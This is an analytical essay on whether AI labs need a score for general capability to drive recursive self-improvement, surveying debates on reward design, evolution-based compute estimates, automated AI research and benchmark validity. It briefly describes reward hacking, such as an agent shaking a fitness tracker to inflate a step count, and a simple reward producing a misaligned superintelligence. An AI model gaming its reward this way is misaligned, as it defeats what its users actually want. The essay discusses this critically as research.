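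Patel also found it very implausible that labs could just automate AI researchers and have them work out how to make models learn from experience. These systems would lack a child's ability to learn, yet they would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills, so the labs' decision to train those skills suggests that they expect models to keep generalising poorly.

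This last inference is weak. A lab that expected far better learners in two years would still want to sell a useful Excel assistant in the meantime.

Patel expected improvement to come from what he called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Agents would do jobs and send what they learned back to a central model, which would combine it. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, and the returns from deployment would diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new.

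A reader of the essay explained in a comment how many copies of a model could together learn a job quickly even if each copy learns slowly. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, and a company has 20,000 copies at work. Together they gather 20,000 days of experience each day, which is worth 20 days of human learning, so they learn the job 20 times as fast as a person would. The commenter noted that war is an exception, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

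### A simple reward in a rich world

Reed and Patel both treat broad ability as something a lab has to assemble from many kinds of practice. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at DeepMind, makes a more optimistic argument. It also relies on contact with a complicated world, but holds that one simple goal could be enough. It proposes that perception, language, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence all develop because they help an agent get more reward.

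In their set-up, an agent receives a single number *R*ₜ at each moment *t* and tries to make the total as large as possible. One common version of the total gives later rewards less weight:

*G* = *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …, with *γ* between 0 and 1

Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. Nothing in this reward refers to intelligence. In an empty room with ten pebbles on the floor, the agent only needs to learn to pick things up. On Earth, there is almost no limit to the abilities that would help it collect more. It could learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or found a pebble-collecting company. The reward is the same in both places, so the need for broader abilities comes entirely from the environment. Silver and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may not matter much.

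The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, whose reward was zero until the end of a game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, but AlphaZero learned all of them, and how to combine them, from that single reward.

Go, however, is a small environment with fixed rules, where an agent can easily play millions of games. The paper's claim about general intelligence is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which is a large gap in the argument. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might pick them up by hand for a very long time, because nothing in its reward indicates that it should learn geology. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argued that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless,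 and that the paper supports it with repeated assertion instead of specific evidence.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing every goal to one number. Suppose a robot can behave in one of three ways, which score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for each. If the reward is a weighted average of speed and safety, the balanced behaviour never gets the highest reward, whatever the weights. With equal weights it scores 4 and each extreme scores 5, and any other weights give one of the extremes an even higher score. Yet a designer who cares most about the worse of the two scores would want the balanced behaviour.

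Some researchers would rather give an agent several rewards at once, as animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain. This is a serious objection to using one number to describe everything people want. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) tried to specify exactly which goals a single reward can express. But the objection does little to support the claim that general intelligence needs a reward for general intelligence, because hunger, thirst and pain don't measure intelligence, separately or added together.

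A more recent debate distinguishes a reward's effect on a system's aims from its effect on the system's capability. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a tiny change to the reward can transform an agent's aims. If AlphaZero had received +1 for losing, it would have become superb at losing. According to one reply in the surrounding discussion, a quite simple reward function would be enough to produce a superintelligence far more capable than people or today's language models, but it would be misaligned, with aims its makers didn't intend.

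The main objection in that discussion is that pushing hard on any single number tends to produce extreme behaviour, so no reward looks safe on its own. That is a good reason not to build such a system, but it doesn't test the claim about capability, which already describes the system as "misaligned". An example from the discussion of Byrnes's post is more useful. Byrnes points out that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while teaching AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that the learner driver has had help from evolution and from years of everyday life, and that engineers spent a century redesigning roads around human abilities. On this account, the difference comes mostly from earlier experience and a helpful environment, neither of which a simple reward function supplies.

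### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, said more four years later about where the rewards might come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data and human opinion. If an expert rates an agent's proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the agent can't learn that an idea the expert dislikes would have worked. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. For example, the reward for a cake recipe should come from people who have eaten the cake.

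Many measurements in the world could serve as rewards, including profits, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Training on any one of them alone would not produce an assistant that does what its users ask. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward by combining the relevant measurements. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the combination. A general assistant built this way would have no fixed score for general capability, since its reward would change with each goal.

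In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that agents could become superhuman by learning from experience, but does not agree that these rewards would be safe. Byrnes notes that an agent could raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. A reward can come from the real world and still measure the wrong thing, so Reed's remedy for Goodhart's law, contact with customers and voters, is only partial. For example, profit is a real outcome, but companies can raise it by cheating.

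*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton from August 2026, agrees that a system without contact with the world may only repeat what it learned in training. It objects that people also learn much from one another through language. An agent that reads a customer's explanation of why a product failed learns more than it would from the sales figure alone. If so, each contact with the world could teach more than a reward-based account suggests, and an agent might need fewer contacts.

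Silver and Sutton's distinction between opinions and consequences is also different from Reed's distinction between inside and outside the lab. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, based on years of work by human mathematicians, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, which is a computer program. Silver and Sutton also count measurements from a materials simulator as a possible grounded reward. Grounded rewards are therefore available inside a sealed data centre for mathematics, much of programming, and anything else where a program can accurately compute an action's consequences.

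They do say that earlier agents trained in simulators never made the jump to reality, where problems are open-ended and many rewards seem ill-defined. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may test how capable agents can become by learning from environments alone. It trains agents by reinforcement learning with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. If those agents became broadly capable inside simulated worlds, Reed's argument would look much weaker.

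### The evolution analogy

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it did not measure intelligence to do it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more surviving offspring, which a better brain sometimes helped with but often didn't. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and say it drove the emergence of natural intelligence.

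The analogy with evolution fits a lab's choice of which model to build on better than it fits training. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, much as the lab compares whole models. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an animal has no drive to maximise reproductive success as such. During its lifetime it learns from hunger, pain and sexual desire, which evolution shaped because they tended to lead to offspring. So neither the signal that selected brains nor the signals that trained them measured general intelligence. I know of no better evidence against the claim that general intelligence *requires* a signal that measures it.

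The cost was enormous. Ajeya Cotra, in an influential forecast of AI progress, used evolution to estimate how much computing it might take to train a transformative AI system. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes this "evolution anchor" as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that on average each one's brain did as much computing as a nematode worm's. The total comes to roughly

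10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

where 10¹⁶ seconds is a few hundred million years. A lab whose largest training run used 10²⁷ operations would have to repeat it a hundred trillion times to match this.

*Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* cites Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's conclusion that computers would take more than another century of Moore's law to match evolution. Effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, has since grown faster than Cotra expected, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but 10⁴¹ is still far out of reach.

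Cotra treated the figure as an upper bound, and nobody has to repeat evolution. Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and each animal provided little information for selection beyond how many offspring it left. Training a language model, by contrast, measures the model's error on every piece of text and calculates how to change each weight to reduce that error.

The figure may also be too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that it covers only the animals' brains. A lab running the process on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment, including the weather, the predators and the food. Sempere thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude. Much of that detail may be unnecessary, since simple games played for an enormously long time might produce the same result, but nobody knows which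 details mattered.

As animals evolved, their environment got harder, because many of the problems an animal faced came from other animals, which were improving too. Silver and Sutton similarly say that an agent's data must keep improving as the agent gets stronger. The real economy produces harder problems without anyone designing them, but in a simulation somebody has to build them.

The signal may not have been simple, either. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between AI safety researchers Tsvi and Abram, Tsvi argues that evolution combined a very rich search with "a very rich feedback signal". Each genome built a brain, which then spent a lifetime learning. Selection therefore tested how well different designs *learn*, and each test took a lifetime.

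Abram replies that AI developers can keep trying after each failure, and that models needn't match people at everything if they can speed up AI research. Abram also cites the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers trained models on about as much text as a person encounters and reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This is modest evidence, because GPT-2 was far from general intelligence, but it suggests that some of language models' inefficiency comes from how labs have chosen to train them.

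A final difficulty is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. Bostrom and Shulman analyse this selection effect. Evolution's success on Earth proves that a process without a score for intelligence can produce it, but is much weaker evidence that such a process usually will, even with 10⁴¹ operations.

### How slow contact with the world has to be

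Reed, Patel, Silver and Sutton do not require an explicit measure of intelligence, which concedes a good deal to people who expect recursive self-improvement. But they all insist that the signal come from the real world, and getting it takes time. Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

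Running more trials at once doesn't remove the delay in getting feedback from the world. Suppose it takes six months to find out whether a restaurant works. A company could open a thousand at once and learn something from each, but it could use those lessons only in the next round, and it would get through ten rounds in five years. An agent that tests training code in runs of 100 seconds gets through 864 rounds in a day. The company could shorten its rounds by relying on early results, such as the first week of bookings, which are some evidence about a restaurant's first year but a less accurate measure.

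Reed suggests that Anthropic could also collect real-world data itself by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. That would be slow and expensive too, so Reed counts it as a form of deployment. Reed, crediting Herbie Bradley, adds that the jobs that need doing may change in response to AI, which would make earlier recordings out of date.

Programming is the clearest exception, because AI companies are their own customers. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write Anthropic's code, the lab sees real results without waiting for anyone outside. Reed accepts this, and it limits one of his conclusions. He argues that policymakers may be wrong to focus on what AI companies do with their models internally, because the next stage of progress will depend on deployment. But a sealed lab could still produce a system that writes software, and perhaps attacks it,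 better than any person, even if it couldn't run a restaurant. That possibility is enough reason for policymakers to monitor how labs use their models internally.

The strongest objection to Reed's argument is that a model might learn very quickly after it leaves the lab. It wouldn't need to know how to run a restaurant in advance if it could learn from the first week's customers what a person learns in ten years. Reed replies that automated researchers couldn't tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a diverse set of real problems to test it on, and that evolution had such a set. But a lab already has problems from mathematics, programming, games and decades of recorded data, and it could test whether a learner trained on some of them picks up the others quickly. Whether these problems are diverse enough depends on how well learning algorithms generalise, and Reed doesn't estimate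 how many real problems would be enough.

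## The case that AI research supplies signal enough

Every AI lab has a large supply of real problems in its own research. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this supply may be enough for recursive self-improvement. Debating Patel in August 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he argued that a computer can check much of AI research, so models can practise it by trial and error, as they already practise coding. Each research task has its own score, and a better method of building AI tends to improve a model at many things at once, so no one has to score general intelligence.

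### Research tasks small enough to practise on

In a typical task, the agent would get one machine with eight H100s, a kind of Nvidia chip, and have to train a language model about the size of GPT-2. It would edit the training code, run it, look at the result and try again, earning a higher reward for a better model. In other tasks, the agent might train an image-recognition model or implement someone else's idea for a new algorithm. Greenblatt presumes that labs already do some of this and could do far more.

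Patel suggested two tasks. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model to a fixed loss. In the other, the agent can use any method to build a model that gets better at a video game the more it plays. The reward in this second task depends only on the game, but a method that earned it might be a general advance in learning from experience, with uses well beyond games.

Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to train on than mathematics. Mathematicians often can't tell whether they are close to a proof, but an agent trying to cut training time from 100 minutes to 50 can see at 75 minutes that it is halfway there. Improvements also tend to combine, and the agent can find them one at a time. Five improvements that each make training 1.2 times as efficient, and don't interfere with one another, together make it about 2.5 times as efficient.

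In Lambert's experience with post-training, however, changes that helped one ability often hurt another. Both accounts can be right, because stacking changes works best when there is a single number to improve, such as the time needed to reach a given loss, and is less reliable when a model has to improve at many abilities at once.

Greenblatt would add short training runs on larger models and a few experiments at full scale. When an agent's real research turned out well, the lab could turn that experiment into another training task. He expects the resulting skill to transfer to full-scale research fairly well, "but not amazing". He bases this partly on the transfer he sees in mathematics and partly on his impression that models already match mediocre machine learning researchers, though he added that such researchers aren't much help.

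### Decisions that small experiments can't settle

When Patel asked which part of AI research was hardest to verify, Greenblatt named decisions about large experiments. A lab makes only a few of these decisions, so an agent can't practise them thousands of times.

Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network at a time, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. An agent that compared it in small runs with a trick that makes training 1.3 times as efficient at every scale would choose the trick, even though the trick is worse in the larger run. Davidson accepts that such methods count against an intelligence explosion driven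 by software alone, but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. That guess concerns forecasts of the explosion and doesn't help an agent that has to recognise such a method from small runs.

Greenblatt suggested that agents could learn to predict large-scale results from small-scale ones, and that labs could train smaller final models to fit in more rounds. He thinks labs already give up some performance for faster rounds, which would help explain why Anthropic's Mythos costs about $50 per million output tokens when GPT-4 cost about $30.

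Patel suspected that many large training runs had failed because of subtle bugs. Greenblatt replied that finding bugs should be one of the easier skills to train. A lab can plant a bug in a working training program and check whether the agent finds it. This is a good answer because the lab knows where it put the bug. Nobody has a similar answer key for which large experiment to run next, and Greenblatt expects AI to struggle most with judgments of that kind.

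Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is more cautious about this stage, even though it argues that a fast explosion would follow. Models have plenty of code to learn from but much less data showing good research taste, and what they learn by reinforcement still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. If that continues, labs may have to build tasks for most parts of the research process, which could delay automation significantly.

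### Five years of progress in one

Greenblatt's median expectation is that once AI matches the top human experts at AI research, it will make four or five years of progress in a single year. Roughly five years of progress, or a little more, separate GPT-3 from Mythos.

Much of that progress came from more computing power, which wouldn't grow nearly as much in one year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Greenblatt estimates that Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. Automated researchers in GPT-3's day would have had to make up the whole difference with better methods.

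Greenblatt estimates that a lab using today's methods and GPT-3's computing power could match the best model of about three years ago, so about six years of better methods have been worth about three years of overall progress. He estimates that five years of overall progress would require very roughly eight years' worth of better methods. Based on his GPT-3 comparison, it would require closer to ten, which makes the forecast somewhat more demanding than he presented it.

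Forethought roughly estimates how fast the process might start. Suppose AI researchers alone would make as much progress as human researchers alone, and the two together supply ten times the mental labour of the humans. If labour accounts for half of research progress and computing for the rest, software improves about three times (10^0.5) as fast, and overall AI progress about doubles. That gives two years of progress in one, so most of Greenblatt's four or five years would have to come from the loop speeding up after that.

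He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at every job, including jobs it has to learn as it goes, around 2033. He also thinks the second milestone would probably follow within a year of the first. These estimates are compatible because the median wait can be shorter than the gap between the median dates. For example, suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which automation arrives in 2029, 2031 and 2032, and the wait after it is one year, five years and one year. AI then beats people at every job in 2030, 2036 and 2033. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, but the median wait is one year.

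Other forecasts vary widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reported that Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

### Ideas with a long feedback loop

Patel doubted that small tasks would teach an agent to come up with ideas like scaling laws, the rules that predict how a model improves as it gets more parameters, data and computing. Researchers worked them out around 2020, and labs used them to plan much larger models. An agent rewarded for lowering the loss of one small model would have little reason to investigate them. Patel also expected the easy discoveries to be gone by 2030, leaving problems more like those at the frontier of mathematics.

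Greenblatt answered that scaling laws take very little time to explain, unlike the deepest ideas in mathematics. He thinks progress in machine learning depends less on deep insight than on a feel for which experiments will work and on getting many small details right. For example, researchers could probably have trained GPT-3 to reason through math problems, with fairly interesting results, if they had got the details right.

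An idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to find. Patel pointed out that many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022, and asked why they had to wait for so much more computing. Greenblatt said that bugs slowed them down, and that plentiful computing lets researchers get away with poorly chosen settings. This partly supports Patel's case, because if self-improvement suddenly accelerated, automated researchers would have to manage without a matching growth in computing. Greenblatt replied that a huge increase in skilled labour would help too.

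Three months later, Patel had largely changed his mind. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics without inventing new fields, and Patel argued that this kind of ability matters even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value one new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI lab mostly wants a method that works, and it can benefit from thousands of well-defined attempts even if no one learns why the best one worked.

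This is a good argument for expecting rapid progress on recipes that a lab can test, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often the next important idea will be very expensive to test.

### How much depends on human experts

In August, Patel attributed the progress since GPT-3 mainly to the industry that turns expert judgment into training data. If models improved because thousands of lawyers, programmers and bankers taught them, automated AI researchers couldn't simply improve them the same way.

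Greenblatt pointed out that labs spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP and the economy would stop without it. Patel is right that a small expense can be essential, but Greenblatt's claim was about *additional* expert data. He thought that removing the last two doublings of that data, leaving a quarter of it, wouldn't make a huge difference. In his view, environments improved mainly because labs learned which ones to build and used AI to build them.

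Patel was then running an experiment on a related question, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes 3.7 times.

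That supports Patel's August position less than it seems to. He explained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in law or medicine. Greenblatt had argued in the debate that such improvements should count as algorithmic, because anyone with some GPUs can study them.

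The experiment does little to settle the original disagreement about experts, because it covered pretraining and the disputed expert data is mostly used in later stages. Its largest runs also used 30,000 times less computing than GPT-3, so it could have missed improvements in model design that help only at larger scales.

Some testimony supports Patel. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, said the work is heavily limited by human expertise. To train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, the company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and there are few of them. McIntyre sells this expertise, so he benefits from its scarcity, but he also sees what slows the work.

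### Skills that no training task contains

Patel's remaining objection was that no self-contained training task can include skills like persuading Congress to pass a bill or turning round a company. He said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do, and he didn't see why a brilliant model would.

Greenblatt would train the model to learn quickly by putting it in a huge variety of unfamiliar situations where it had limited resources and mistakes could leave it worse off. If it were sent to the chipmaker TSMC, it would start without an engineer's knowledge and acquire it on the job. He thinks most fields are shallow enough for a very capable generalist to get up to speed fairly quickly.

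His best example was software. In an hour, a current model can understand a large codebase about as well as a person might after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from a year or two earlier could perhaps match a person's first day. This is evidence of fast learning, but a codebase is an easy test because it is all text and the model can read it at once, whereas much of what a TSMC engineer knows has never been written down.

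Patel then asked how an automated lab would know that its next model had such skills. People at OpenAI had to try GPT-4.5 to see that it was disappointing. Greenblatt suggested testing the model on kinds of tasks kept out of training and on real-world tasks that take a few days. Success over a few days would be some evidence about success over longer periods.

He also argued that the model might not need political or commercial skill to transform the world, because AI that was extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories could do so without it. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and Maxim guns, when understanding Parliament would hardly matter. This is a strong reason to take the scenario seriously, but it supports a narrower conclusion, because a system that transforms the world through superhuman engineering doesn't show that practice at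 AI research produces *general* capability.

### What happens when the human data runs out

Forethought's essay examines whether a shortage of data would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI researchers improve AI so quickly that the supply of computing hardly changes. An earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), argued that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The new essay distinguishes three kinds of data shortage.

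| Shortage | Example of what is missing | Effect on the explosion, according to Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More text like the text a lab already has | Not significant |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills already in the data | Slows it once AI passes the best human work |
| Coverage | Skills that don't appear in the data at all | Slows it early on, when AI invents new techniques |

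The amount of data matters little because software progress, by definition, means getting the same ability from less computing power and data. Researchers can also reuse data in each new experiment.

Improving the quality of the data is harder. Labs have done it by throwing out the worst data and paying for the best. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models for training. This brings the data closer to what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the level of the best work a lab can easily get from human experts or from their existing work. To exceed that level, AI has to create better examples than any it has seen. It can think for much longer about each one, or build problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but both take more effort than copying an expert.

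Forethought expects the loss of human examples to slow the intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose it would have taken four months to get from human-level AI to something somewhat better, and another month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer without human examples, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, so the second is still four times as fast.

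The arithmetic works because the delay is the same 50% for both steps. Forethought expects this because neither step has a stock of better human examples available. But replacing those examples could still get harder, since people can check a slightly superhuman experiment more easily than a vastly superhuman one. If the second step took seven times as long as it would have with human examples, it would take seven months, and progress would have slowed down. Forethought gives good reasons to think AI can keep making better data, but less reason to think that doing so won't get harder.

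The essay calls the coverage problem a "paradigm tax". Models understand the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no comparable body of text and code will exist. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough for a model that learns from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. AI might therefore match human researchers on the techniques it inherits, then fall behind them when working with its own inventions.

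The lab could address this problem by generating a large library about each new technique, or by finding ways for models to learn from less. Forethought thinks there are many promising options, and would be surprised if all these data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long. The essay bases this estimate on judgment rather than calculation.

A reader of the newsletter version objected that good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which means learning a lot from a few recent results. If so, a lab might need AI that learns about as efficiently as people *before* the explosion could begin, yet such AI is one of the things the explosion is supposed to produce. Forethought's partial answer is that AI could make up for inefficient learning by working fast, in large numbers and with constant checking. This might be enough to start the process, but it makes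 the early stage look like the hardest part to predict.

### Trained networks and learning algorithms

At the end of the explosion, the lab would have AI that was superhuman at research but had never practised most jobs. Forethought agrees with sceptics that such a network couldn't do those jobs immediately. Its argument is about the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into skill. The AlphaZero algorithm can train a network to play either chess or Go, even though a network trained only on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, but they can also learn string theory.

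So the jaggedness that Reed describes is evidence about what particular networks have learned, but it may be weak evidence of how far a better learning algorithm would transfer.

The examples don't all support the forecast equally well. AlphaZero can move from chess to Go because both games have exact rules and take very little computation to play. The transformer can learn from images when it gets a great many of them. Both show that one algorithm can master different subjects with enough data, but Forethought's forecast depends on an algorithm that can master a new subject with little data. Forethought says nobody knows how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. It suggests several ways to reach such an algorithm, including better learning within a model's working context and practice on synthetic versions of a few real examples.

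Human beings are the best example, since people learn new subjects from little data. But we evolved in a messy physical world full of other people, and then turned out to be capable of mathematics. A lab would hope for transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics and computer games to the messy world. The human case shows that a learning algorithm can generalize far beyond the problems that shaped it, but not that it would generalize as far from any starting point.

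### How a lab would recognise the better learner

Even if a superb learning algorithm is possible, somebody has to find it among the alternatives. Reed doubts that automated researchers could do this without a diverse set of real problems. Forethought proposes developing algorithms on some digital tasks, testing them on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and repeating this until an algorithm transfers well. For example, an algorithm developed on coding and mathematics might have to learn World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and a badly designed government computer system.

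Suppose algorithm A needs 1,000 attempts to learn a kind of coding task and algorithm B needs 300. On unfamiliar accounting software, A needs 1,200 and B needs 2,500. B seems to rely on something specific to coding, so the lab drops it. If algorithm C needs only 100 attempts at each, it is better than both. The lab can establish this with a score for coding, a score for accounting and a count of attempts, without a score for general intelligence. It would have to weigh one task against the other only if no algorithm was best at both. That will happen often with small improvements, but it matters less for the large jump in learning efficiency that Forethought's forecast depends on.

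Cindy Wu, replying to Patel's November essay on X, objected that defining a metric that models can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that a lab could measure a model of any design by how quickly it masters a game it has never seen, whether it could work out general relativity from data that stops in 1700, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and its prediction loss on text kept out of training.

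*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figure mainly shows that the models have got better at predicting OpenAI's code. Giving a model a game it hasn't seen tests learning more directly. A lab with thousands of varied games could compare learning algorithms reasonably well, and AI could build many of the games.

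Repeating the process gradually spoils the test. Whenever a lab rejects an algorithm because it did badly on the accounting software, that result influences the lab's choice of the next one, and after enough rounds the software no longer counts as unfamiliar. The lab can address this by saving fresh tasks for a final check.

A harder problem is that digital tasks share features that real tasks may lack. The computer usually gives a result quickly, and the agent can start again without penalty. An algorithm might depend on these features without anyone noticing, because every new digital task would have them too. Greenblatt's idea of using tasks where mistakes have lasting effects would remove some of the difference, but only real tasks could show whether anything important was still missing.

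Reed's objection therefore still applies to the last stage of testing, though it no longer shows that a lab would be choosing blindly. Labs have some real tasks to use, starting with their own research, and they can pay experts and run trials that last a few days. Forethought also argues that a lab is better placed than evolution, because it can measure transfer and aim for it, whereas evolution did not select for human learning that would transfer to modern jobs.

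The algorithm would still need experience of each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from after four months. Companies might refuse to share that data because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects deals that reserve each company's data for its own use, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail, and that enough such setbacks would lengthen the process by several years.

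## What a measure of general capability would have to do

If one learning algorithm does better than another on every test, a lab can choose between them without a score for general capability. Often neither is better on every test, and then somebody has to decide how much each test counts.

Suppose a model scores 50 on each of three tasks: coding, writing and planning. Update X changes the scores to 70, 50 and 40, and update Y changes them to 52, 54 and 56. A lab can adopt only one. If the tasks count equally, Y has the higher average, at 54 against 53.3. If coding counts double, X has the higher average, at 57.5 against 53.5.

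A much smaller increase than doubling changes the result. With the other two weights at 1, the updates tie when coding has a weight of about 1.11. A lab should choose Y if it thinks coding is 10% more important than the other tasks and X if it thinks coding is 12% more important, but hardly anyone could defend a weight that exact.

Y beats the original model on all three tasks, so it counts as an improvement however the tasks are weighted. A loop that kept only changes like Y could run for a while without anyone ranking the tasks. But such changes get rarer as the number of tasks grows. If a change has an 80% chance of doing no harm on each task, and the tasks are independent, it has a 51% chance of harming none of three tasks and about a one in 70,000 chance of harming none of fifty. Real tasks overlap, so the true odds are better, but Lambert's experience of post-training suggests that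 trade-offs are common.

### Six requirements

To replace people's judgment in cases like X and Y, a measure would need at least the following.

1. Wide coverage. An ability that the measure leaves out can get worse without anyone noticing. A test of coding and writing alone would have missed the drop in planning under X.
2. Weights that somebody can defend, since they decide the close cases. A hospital and a software company would probably choose different ones.
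3. Validity for tasks that nobody tested. General capability includes tasks outside any test, so the score has to predict how well a model does on those.
4. Headroom above present systems. If the current model already gets nearly full marks, its successor can't do visibly better.
5. A low cost and a short delay for each reading.
6. Resistance to being optimised. The score has to keep tracking capability after a loop has spent months trying to raise it, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it would.

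Chess is a good example of a test that lost its validity. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect (quoted in Hackett, *The biggest mistake in AI research*). People use memory, analysis and other general abilities to play chess, because evolution didn't prepare them for the game. Engineers could build in shortcuts that work only for chess, so their programs became superhuman players that could do nothing else.

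A benchmark can quickly lose most of its room to measure improvement. This happened to FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd recalled predicting that models would reach 32% by the end of the year. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September, so even a much better model can gain only six more points.

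A test also needs many tasks to detect small gains. Suppose two candidate models each pass about half of *n* independent pass-or-fail tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the typical error due to luck, is √(0.5/*n*). For a one-percentage-point difference to be twice that size, each model has to attempt about 20,000 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number because some of the luck cancels out, but a lab that wants to detect small improvements across many abilities still needs a very large test.

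The resources a measure uses and the delay before it gives a result matter most when it serves as a training reward. A score for choosing successors mainly has to detect small differences between whole systems.

### Legg and Hutter's sum over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then include every environment that a computer program could produce:

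Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all computable environments *μ*

Here *π* is the agent, and *V* is the total reward it can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

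The formula has excellent coverage and plenty of headroom, but no one can calculate it. It includes infinitely many environments, and it requires finding the shortest program that produces each one, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

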